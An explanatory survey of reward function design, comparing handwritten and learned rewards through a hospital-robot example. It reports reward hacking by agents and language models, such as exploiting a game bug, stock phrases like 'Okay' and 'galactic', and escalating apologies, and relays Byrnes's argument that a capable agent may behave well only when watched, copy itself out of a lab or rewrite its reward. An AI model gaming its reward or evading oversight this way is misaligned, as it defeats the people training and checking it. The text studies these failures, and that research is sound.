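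Checking how closely a proxy tracks the true reward may not reveal that it is a bad proxy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that the correlation can break down once an agent optimizes the proxy strongly, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Pan and colleagues found that true reward could fall even when it was clearly correlated with the proxy, though this did not happen with the most closely correlated pairs. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing policies with a trusted one, but every detector did little better than chance in at least one task.

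More capable agents did not always do worse. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let it survive without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in a reward from gaps in the environment, such as this bug, that designers usually have to fix in the environment itself.

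The insulin task raises a different doubt, about what counts as the true reward. The proxy measured medical risk, and larger networks lowered that risk by using more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was based on the patient's expected bill, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment.

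### An urgent delivery

Suppose the hospital has set the collision penalty at 500, and the robot has to bring adrenaline to a patient with a severe allergic reaction. The delivery adds 100 to the robot's reward, and each step of delay subtracts 0.5.

| | Short cut | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tray | 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 | 10 − 3 − 0.5 = 6.5 |
| Adrenaline | 100 − 10 − 10 = 80 | 100 − 30 − 0.5 = 69.5 |

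The short cut is now the right choice, but a robot with the routine weights will take the long route. A collision is as bad as before, but delay is ten times as bad, and with c = 500 the short cut is better once the penalty per step exceeds about 0.24.

The designer can make urgency an input to the function, which then applies a penalty of 0.05 or 0.5 per step depending on how urgent the tray is. This works, and the function is still fixed and handwritten. But someone has to set the input correctly, and ward staff who get faster deliveries by marking trays as urgent will be tempted to mark too many.

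The designer of a fixed function has to foresee every circumstance that could change what the robot should do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a robot that finds a vase in its path while carrying boxes across a room. Normally it should go round the vase. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase no longer matters. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, it matters again. The designer can add an input for each of these cases after hearing about it, but the first robot to meet a new case will have a function without that input.

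### What a reward for each step can't express

Some goals can't be expressed as a reward for each step, even if the designer foresees everything. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that rewards that depend only on the current step, called *Markov* rewards, can't always make a chosen set of policies better than all the others. One of its examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

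The hospital robot illustrates the proof. Suppose it drives through two corridors on every trip and can keep to the left or the right in each. People can get used to either side, so left in both and right in both are equally acceptable, but switching sides confuses them. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The two acceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs have the same total, L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

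Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and solves a set of linear inequalities. When they picked sets of policies at random in very small environments, many had no suitable reward, especially when the acceptable policies differed a lot. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, so this doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

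For some tasks, each environment has a reward function that works, but no single reward function works in all of them. This result matters to a manufacturer that sells the same robot to many hospitals.

The usual reply is to give the robot a memory. If its state records which side it kept to in the first corridor, the reward can penalize switching. Bowling and colleagues show that if a person's preferences satisfy the four classic conditions of utility theory, they can always be represented by a reward that may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the increase in utility from adding that step to the history. Their fifth condition is needed only if the reward has to ignore the past. Storing a whole history is impractical, but here the robot only needs to remember which side it kept to in one corridor.

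Memory doesn't help when the preferences break one of the first four conditions. The head nurse might have no view on whether five minutes of delay is better or worse than frightening one patient. If she found them equally bad, she would prefer the delay once it was ten seconds shorter, but she might still have no view. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be incomparable in this way. A reward function always ranks one outcome above the other or treats them as equal, so it would assign her a judgment she hasn't made.

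She might also say that no amount of saved time could justify even a tiny increase in the chance of killing someone. This violates the continuity condition, because no added risk of death would then be small enough for saved time to offset it. This objection to reward functions is weaker, since a hospital that lets a robot move at all has accepted some small risk.

Research on human judgement has found that people often choose inconsistently. Bowling and colleagues argue that such choices can come from pursuing a consistent goal badly, so inconsistency alone doesn't rule out a single reward. This is a fair point in theory, but a designer who has only the choices to go on can't tell a mistake from a goal that doesn't fit a single reward.

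### More than one number

Using several rewards at once removes some of these limits. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several components that picks out that set.

Two components are enough for the two corridors. The first gives 1 for keeping left in the first corridor and −1 for keeping left in the second. The other component reverses these signs. A robot that keeps to the same side in both corridors gets a total of 0 on each component, while one that switches sides gets −1 on one of them. So the designer can require a total of at least 0 on both components, and the robot needs no memory.

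The restriction to deterministic policies is important because a robot that tosses a coin in each corridor also averages 0 on both components, although it switches sides on half its trips. As with multi-objective reinforcement learning, using several numbers only postpones the head nurse's choice between delay and fright.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

Designers could live with an imperfect proxy if raising it never did any harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy *unhackable*. A pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

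J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, almost every pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one of the functions treats every policy as equally good.

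Suppose the right collision penalty for the hospital robot is 200, and the designer sets it at 150. The robot takes the long route under either penalty, so the error looks harmless. Now compare always taking the short cut with a policy that takes the long route on 80% of trips and stays parked otherwise:

| | Proxy return (c = 150) | True return (c = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short cut | 6 | 5 |
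| Long route on 80% of trips, otherwise parked | 5.48 | 5.44 |

The proxy puts the short cut first and the true reward puts it second, so the pair is hackable.

A fixed function generally falls short because expected return is a sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward function. By mixing policies, an agent can adjust those frequencies gradually in many directions. If the weights of two reward functions differ in more than scale, some adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that leaving out terms or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes usually doesn't prevent this.

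The definition is very strict, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble. With c = 150, for example, a robot that learns well still ends up on the long route. The definition also depends on which policies are compared. If the robot can only stay parked or always take one of the two routes, both penalties rank its options in the same order, so the pair is unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this fact to prove that its corrected proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one for the proxy and a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers a comparison that designers care about. A proxy may therefore be safe enough for a particular robot, even though the theorem rules out one that is safe however an agent optimizes it.

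### Several people

So far, the true reward has reflected one person's preferences. Now suppose the hospital consults two patients. Ana is waiting for painkillers, and her preferences match a collision penalty of 50. Ben is in the waiting room, and his preferences match a penalty of 1,000.

| | Short cut | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6.95 |
| Ben | −11 | 6 |
| Sum | −3 | 12.95 |
| Sum, with Ana's numbers multiplied by 20 | 149 | 145 |

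Adding up Ana's and Ben's scores favours the long route. Multiplying all of Ana's scores by 20 doesn't change any of her preferences, but the sum then favours the short cut. Utility theory gives no reason to prefer one scale to the other, so someone has to make a moral judgement about how much Ana's wishes count against Ben's.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen for the point that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on each person's assessment of their own good. A society also has to decide collectively which values to pursue, so some people will always disagree with the result. This applies to any decision that affects several people, whether a robot or a hospital board makes it. A written penalty at least lets the people affected see what the board decided.

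### The comparison with contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists and lawyers accept that nobody can write a complete contract, because the parties can't think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't check every fact. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Designers of reward functions leave gaps for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the resulting errors are routine and mostly unavoidable.

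Contracts work despite their gaps because much of what binds the parties comes from norms outside the text. A worker paid for each box she moves will walk round a vase even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that a court or her boss would blame her for breaking it, or that she would blame herself. A robot rewarded for each box has only its reward function to go on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that solving this problem will require machines that can consult outside norms, as people do. They don't propose building in a fixed list of norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

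Contract theory also suggests that when some outcomes are hard to measure, a designer may do well to reward the measurable ones less than they deserve. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Suppose the hospital can't measure how much the robot frightens people, and the collision penalty is 50. With the usual time penalty of 0.05 per step, the robot cuts through the waiting room. If the designer lowers the time penalty to 0.01, the robot goes round, as it would with any collision penalty above about 21. The time penalty is then too low for the delay alone, but this makes up for the missing penalty for frightening people.

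### Handwritten, fixed, or a single number

The table gives a rough judgement of how far three changes would help with each difficulty.

| Difficulty | Learn the function from people's judgements | Revise the function during use | Use several numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome nobody listed | may help | helps once someone notices | no |
| A circumstance nobody foresaw | may help | helps after the first case | no |
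| A rule that links two moments | only with memory | only with memory | often |
| A proxy that is slightly wrong | may shrink the error | limits the damage | no |
| Values that one person can't compare | no | no | postpones the choice |
| People who disagree | no | no | makes the conflict visible |

Only the first two difficulties come mainly from writing the function by hand. The results by Skalse and colleagues and by Abel and colleagues apply no matter where the function came from. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about functions that stay fixed, and their remedy works even if every version is handwritten and incomplete.

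### Reading the written function as evidence

A robot can also treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer tests a function in certain training environments and picks one that leads to good behaviour there. The function is therefore good evidence about situations like those in training and poor evidence about others. (Ratner and colleagues' method for combining several written functions uses the same kind of inference.)

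In their model, the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes down the weights w is proportional to

exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour that w produces in training)

The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing weights. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the written weights, the probability of each possible set of true weights. Two sets that would have produced the same behaviour in training remain equally likely unless the robot's prior favoured one.

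Suppose the hospital robot's designer tested it only by day, when nobody sleeps in the waiting room. The robot would have behaved the same way in those tests whatever the penalty for hitting a sleeping patient, so the designer can't use them to work out how large the penalty should be. If penalties of up to 5,000 remain plausible, a cautious robot assumes the penalty is 5,000. It then scores the short cut at night as 9 − 0.005 × 5,000 = −16 and goes round, as the head nurse wanted.

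Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer rewarded the robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. In the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that optimized this reward as written drove through lava on its way to the target. A robot that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them at each step reliably avoided the lava when its inputs identified each type of terrain.

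In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. It still avoided lava in most cases when the designer's reward used those measurements directly. All the methods did worse when a program first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target. The program could misclassify lava as the target, which made the literal robot perform worse. Inverse reward design had to make inferences from behaviour planned on the classified terrain, and it did worse because those classifications are not a linear function of the measurements.

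A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. It would refuse to use a new lift that saved 30 steps if nothing in training had shown that lifts are safe. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's inputs and that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern. Inferring the weights therefore can't make the robot hurry with adrenaline if none of its inputs distinguishes adrenaline from a routine tray.

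Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would do better if they asked the designer when unsure. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) develops this approach for cases where people write a bad reward because they have wrong beliefs about the robot. Its method uses the likely causes of the error to choose questions that reveal what the person meant.

### Rewards that depend only on visible behaviour

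The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that the problem remains unsolved for highly capable agents. Almost all published reward functions depend only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world, so a penalty for stealing is really a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn this difference, behave well when observed, and look for chances to misbehave. The hospital robot's collision penalty has a milder version of the same fault, because the robot incurs no penalty when it brushes past someone too lightly to trigger the bumper switch.

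Byrnes describes another problem that even a perfect reward function would not solve. A planning agent usually judges its plans by a learned estimate of future reward, and that estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. Training corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has copied itself out of the laboratory or rewritten its own reward function.

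Stopping training early might keep the agent from learning to exploit errors in the reward. But its goals would then depend on what it happened to learn first and how it extends that to new situations. Byrnes writes that he has no elegant solution to this dilemma.

His argument is a prediction about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that learns much as he thinks the brain does. He believes it would also apply to language models if they owed most of their ability to reinforcement learning. He thinks better reward functions are possible, citing human social instincts as evidence. On his account, the brain rewards people partly for what they are thinking, such as imagining a friend's approval, so a person can feel bad about a theft that nobody will discover. Some people steal anyway, so the evidence is only partly reassuring.

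## How learned reward models compare

A designer can fit a reward function to people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. A person compares two outputs, such as two answers from a language model or two short videos of a robot, and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, a program searches for a function whose scores agree with them. The head nurse could take part without specifying any penalties.

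### From choices to numbers

The usual method assumes that people choose with some randomness, and that the odds depend on the gap between the two scores. For outputs A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

In the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their scores. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first trajectory leads by 1 and 88% when it leads by 2. A trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so choices between whole trajectories provide information about the rewards for single steps.

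To fit the scores, the program minimizes a loss. Each comparison adds

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the model gives A an 88% chance of being picked, the loss rises by 0.13 when the person picks A and by 2.13 when the person picks B, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit.

Suppose the hospital robot's designer keeps 10 for a delivery and 0.05 per step, and wants the nurse's choices to determine the collision penalty c. She answers three questions about routes with known risks:

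| The nurse prefers the long route to… | This means that | So c is |
|---|---|---|
| the short cut | 7 − 0.001c > 9 − 0.02c | above 105 |
| staying parked | 7 − 0.001c > 0 | below 7,000 |
| a short cut with a 1% collision risk | 7 − 0.001c > 9 − 0.01c | above 222 |

Taken literally, her answers allow any penalty between 222 and 7,000. Applied to these expected returns, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at about 1,120.

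The fitted collision penalty, c, also depends on how consistently the nurse answers. If she answers only the first question, many times, and picks the long route nine times in ten, the best fit is c = 221, because σ(0.019 × 221 − 2) is 0.9. If she picks it every time, the loss keeps falling as c rises, so there is no finite best fit. A distracted nurse therefore gets a smaller collision penalty than an attentive one with the same values.

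Her preferences also depend on whether she knows the risks. The questions in the table give them, but a recording of a single trip doesn't. In 98% of recordings of the short cut, the robot arrives sooner without a collision, so she might well prefer them. When a recording shows a collision, her preference for an uneventful trip by the long route implies only that 9 − c is less than 7, or that c is above 2. Shi and Knox avoid this problem by inventing trips with thousands of extra steps.

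Comparisons can also replace the written terms altogether. A neural network takes in the robot's camera images and produces a reward for each step. The program adjusts the whole network to lower the same loss. If the nurse keeps rejecting clips in which a patient flinches, the network can learn to give flinching a low reward, even though nobody wrote a term for it.

### The backflip and the Atari games

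Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this was affordable with neural networks. In their system, an agent practised while people compared clips of it lasting one or two seconds, and a program kept refitting the reward to their answers. To allow for careless answers, they assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. (With the nurse who picks the long route nine times in ten, this assumption would raise c from 221 to 254.)

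In the best-known result from Christiano and colleagues, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves and judged the results by watching. They did not test hand-written reward functions for the same behaviours, though they thought it unclear how anyone would write them.

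"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" directly compares learned rewards with written ones on standard tasks, where the written reward was hidden from the agent and used to measure its performance. Contractors chose between some pairs of clips, and a program that always preferred the clip with the higher written reward chose between others.

| Task | Source of the comparisons | Result, against training on the written reward |
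|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700, from people or the program | nearly level |
| The same tasks | 1,400, from the program | slightly better |
| BeamRider and Pong | 3,300, from the program | level or close |
| Seaquest | the program | close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | the program | worse |
| Q*bert | 5,500, from people | never passed the first level |
| Enduro | 5,500, from people | better |

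Agents were scored on the handwritten reward, so a learned reward could do better only by being easier to learn from. In Enduro, an untrained agent seldom overtakes another car by chance, but the contractors also gave it credit for getting closer to the car in front. A different learning algorithm, trained on the game's own score, did about as well as the agent trained on their feedback. In a task with a four-legged robot, feedback from people told to prefer clips of it standing upright helped more than a handwritten bonus for standing upright.

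Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, based on five hours' work at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Agents that learn from comparisons still need to explore, however. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), agents were trained with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, but made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. When an agent makes no progress, its clips give people little basis for preferring one over another. Recordings of expert play helped the agents begin to make progress in Montezuma's Revenge.

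### When the model stops changing

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning and not updating the reward model afterwards. In Pong, the network sometimes learned only part of the goal from these early clips. The resulting agent avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally could go on forever.

Developers of language models often collect comparisons, fit a reward model, freeze it, and then train the policy against it. Once frozen, a learned model is as fixed as a handwritten one. A penalty of 1,120 derived from the nurse's answers stays the same when she changes her mind, just as it would if an engineer had typed it in. The theorems about fixed functions and imperfect proxies also apply to learned models, which contain many small errors that an optimizer can find.

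### Higher scores and worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimized to increase a learned score. Having people judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large, 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons based on its scores, which they called gold scores. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and checked them with the large one.

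The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues describe this in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the new policy's answers have moved from those of the original. They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

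- best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

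Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model policy gained less from the training but didn't exploit the reward model more than a smaller policy did. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks exploited five of their nine written proxies more, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so the two results don't establish a difference between written and learned rewards.

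This experiment used another reward model in place of a human, with the same architecture and no lapses of attention. Real people might make other mistakes or notice problems that the model missed.

Direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the results of these algorithms, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

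How much would more comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the original policy. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can at best pick the best suitable answer among those 2M. The best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s beats the average by at most about s√(2 ln n). Moving further from the original policy than the comparisons support brings no further gain, and it risks a loss if the reward model is imperfect.

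Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 would raise √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this curve in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge and much smaller reward models. For the smallest model, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a plain logarithm explained 99.0% and growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The evidence is therefore much stronger for steep diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and their judge was again a model.

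### Long training in 2026

The most detailed evidence on long training runs comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained one language model to reply as a clinical counsellor and another to write short stories, each against a fixed reward model fitted to people's choices. The counselling reward model came from the judgements of clinical psychologists. Training ran for 200 steps of 512 responses each, and they used a separate benchmark for each task to estimate the responses' real quality.

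Both reward-model scores kept rising, but the counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark one down for beginning with "Okay", because the harm comes from repetition across thousands of replies, which no single comparison shows.

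Baldo and colleagues tried to teach the reward model to recognize the tricks they had found. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the worse response contained one of these patterns to the original 30,000 or so, and fitted a new reward model. When a policy was trained on the new model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the patterns it exploited were new. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

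The reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem, since it was 78.5% for the old model and 78.6% for the new one. As with the nurse's recorded deliveries, training moves the policy beyond the outputs in the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes this problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

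These benchmarks are only estimates of quality, and two tasks are a small sample. But the declines appear in tasks that people want language models to do, whereas Gao and colleagues had to use an artificial judge throughout.

### Training another agent on the same reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learned reward function can be reused for other agents. They fitted a reward while one agent was learning, froze it, and trained new agents on it from scratch.

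In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons. With more practice, the first agent did better by the true reward, but the new agents did worse. They suspect that the comparisons caused this, because a well-practised agent produces mostly good clips. The network then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but gets little information about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

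The same thing could happen on the ward. Once the first robot always takes the service corridors, the nurse sees hardly any clips of the waiting room, so the network's scores there are mostly guesses. This doesn't affect the first robot, which never goes there. But a new robot that enters the waiting room might find a spot that the network happens to score highly, and stay there.

McKinney and colleagues tested learned reward networks in a small grid with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in one of them. Some networks gave high scores to places in the other room that the first agent had rarely visited. New agents trained on a single network often did much worse than the first agent, and some received almost no reward. Averaging five networks removed these failures because the networks seldom made the same large errors. The experiments used simple tasks and simulated preferences,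 so a larger system may need a different remedy.

A handwritten function avoids this particular failure because its formula gives a collision the same penalty whichever robot is driving. It can still lead the new robot into a bad state if the formula leaves something out.

### What people are assumed to be judging

The standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards inside the two clips. For example, two ten-step clips might both start 40 steps from the ward, with the robot driving towards the ward in the first and away from it in the second. Each clip has a total cost of 0.5, so the model predicts an even split, although the nurse will surely prefer the first.

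Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or shortfall from the best possible behaviour. When no chance events are involved:

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the best return available from a state. Leaving out collisions, V is 8 at the start of both clips, 8.5 after driving ten steps towards the ward, and 7.5 after driving ten steps away. The regrets are 8 − (−0.5 + 8.5) = 0 and 8 − (−0.5 + 7.5) = 1, so the model now predicts that the nurse picks the first clip 73% of the time.

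Knox and colleagues taught 50 people what each outcome was worth in dollars for a delivery van on a grid, then collected 1,812 choices from them about the van. The regret model predicted these choices slightly better than the usual model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. It typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model. Both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

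Knox and colleagues then used the choices to fit the weights of hand-written reward terms, such as reaching the destination or hitting a sheep. With large sets of choices, both models produced near-optimal driving. With small sets, the regret model did so more often than the usual model. The usual model's results also depended on a second batch of choices, which Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

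If the nurse judges by regret but the program assumes that she adds up rewards, the fitted function will include a reward for approaching the ward. This error may be harmless. She judges by the true reward plus V(end) − V(start), and adding this difference in potential does not change the best policy when there are no chance events.

An unknown constant added to the reward at each step is more dangerous. The extra 0.1 per step that sends the robot circling the corridors adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the predicted choices don't change. Under the usual model, no number of comparisons between equal-length clips can rule it out. Many researchers give every run the same length, which makes the constant irrelevant, but the robot's trips end when it arrives. The nurse's choices between whole routes of different lengths would determine the constant.

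The regret model also has a weakness, since it assumes that people recognize good decisions regardless of whether luck affected the outcome. Someone who watches the robot dash through the waiting room without touching anyone may see only a fast delivery and overlook the risk of a collision.

### Inspecting a learned reward

An auditor can read the robot's handwritten function in a minute and object to any number in it, but may still not foresee its effects. In Booth and colleagues' study, more than half the participants wrote four numbers that failed on the hardest layout. When the function is a neural network, just finding out what it rewards takes an investigation.

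*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined networks trained directly on the true reward, which should be easier to learn from than human choices. In one small grid, the agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal square. Tests with altered images showed that the network gave a high score whenever no goal was visible. It had seemed to learn the reward perfectly because, in normal play, the goal disappears from view only when the agent is standing on it. In the Atari game Seaquest, another network's output depended most on the score display.

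Agents trained on the grid network still did well, even in a version with two goals where the network's outputs were badly wrong. So a strange mechanism inside a reward network doesn't prove that the network will train bad behaviour, which makes an audit harder to interpret. The same network would fail if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because an agent could then earn a high score by removing the goals instead of reaching them.

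### Choosing between them

| | Handwritten function | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to foresee | the outcomes that matter and how to measure them | the situations in which people should compare outputs |
| Legibility | anyone can read the terms and weights, though the effects may surprise them | finding out what it rewards takes experiments |
| New situations | the formula still applies, and ignores whatever it leaves out | scores can be arbitrary where comparisons were scarce |
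| Typical exploits | omitted outcomes, hints that can be collected repeatedly, sensors that can be fooled | features that went along with people's choices, such as length, apologies or stock phrases |
| Cost of revision | little for changing a number, more for a new sensor, then retraining the policy | new comparisons and a new fit, then retraining the policy |
| Whose judgement counts | whoever sets the weights | whoever makes the comparisons, and whoever chooses and instructs them |

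Pooling several people's comparisons doesn't settle how much each person's wishes should count. Suppose Ana, the patient waiting for painkillers, always chooses the short cut, and Ben always chooses the long route. If they answer equally often, the fitted penalty is 105, which makes the two routes worth the same, just as it would for one person who can't decide. If nine people side with Ben for every one who sides with Ana, the penalty rises to 221, regardless of how badly the tenth person needs the medicine.

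Writing a reward by hand makes most sense when the important outcomes are few and measurable, when training will be long, or when someone outside the project must be able to check what the system is rewarded for. Baldo and colleagues note that rewards a program can verify, such as unit tests for code, sustain much longer training than reward models fitted to preferences. A handwritten term is also useful for rare and serious harms. If people compared 5,500 pairs of ordinary trips by the long route, they would see about 11 collisions, which is very little data for learning how bad a collision is.

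A learned reward model is the better choice when people can recognize good work but can't define it, as with a backflip, a story or a considerate reply to a patient. It works best if designers keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes and stop training when an independent measure of quality starts to fall. Rubrics, which are written criteria for a language model to check, are an intermediate option, but they cover only what their writers thought of. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists using the same rubric to rate language models' answers agreed poorly.

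Many jobs have some outcomes that a sensor can measure and others that a person must judge. A bumper switch can count the hospital robot's collisions, but only a person can tell that a patient was frightened. A designer can keep the hand-written collision penalty and learn only the rest of the reward from the nurse's choices. Baldo and colleagues got better results in both their tasks when they added hand-written penalties to the learned score.

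## Combining written penalties with learned rewards in language models

Developers of language models seldom train on a learned score alone. Even in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they take a reward fitted to people's choices and subtract a written penalty when the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards by source: models fitted to preferences, rules that a program can check, and language models that act as judges. One project can draw on all of these. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. They tried rewards based on a format rule, a score against human labels, and another model's judgment of which description best fitted the video.

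For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes only at the end of the reply, and designers don't usually discount it, so they can treat the whole reply as a single action.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Suppose the hospital robot can also talk, and a patient asks when her painkillers will arrive. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the language model as it was before this round of training. It gives every possible reply y some probability. Training looks for a policy π that maximizes

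E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the learned score, β is a penalty weight, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) over the policy's own replies.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

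β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

The odds of one reply against another are therefore multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives a certain reply with probability 0.1, and its score is 1 higher than that of every other reply:

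| β | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

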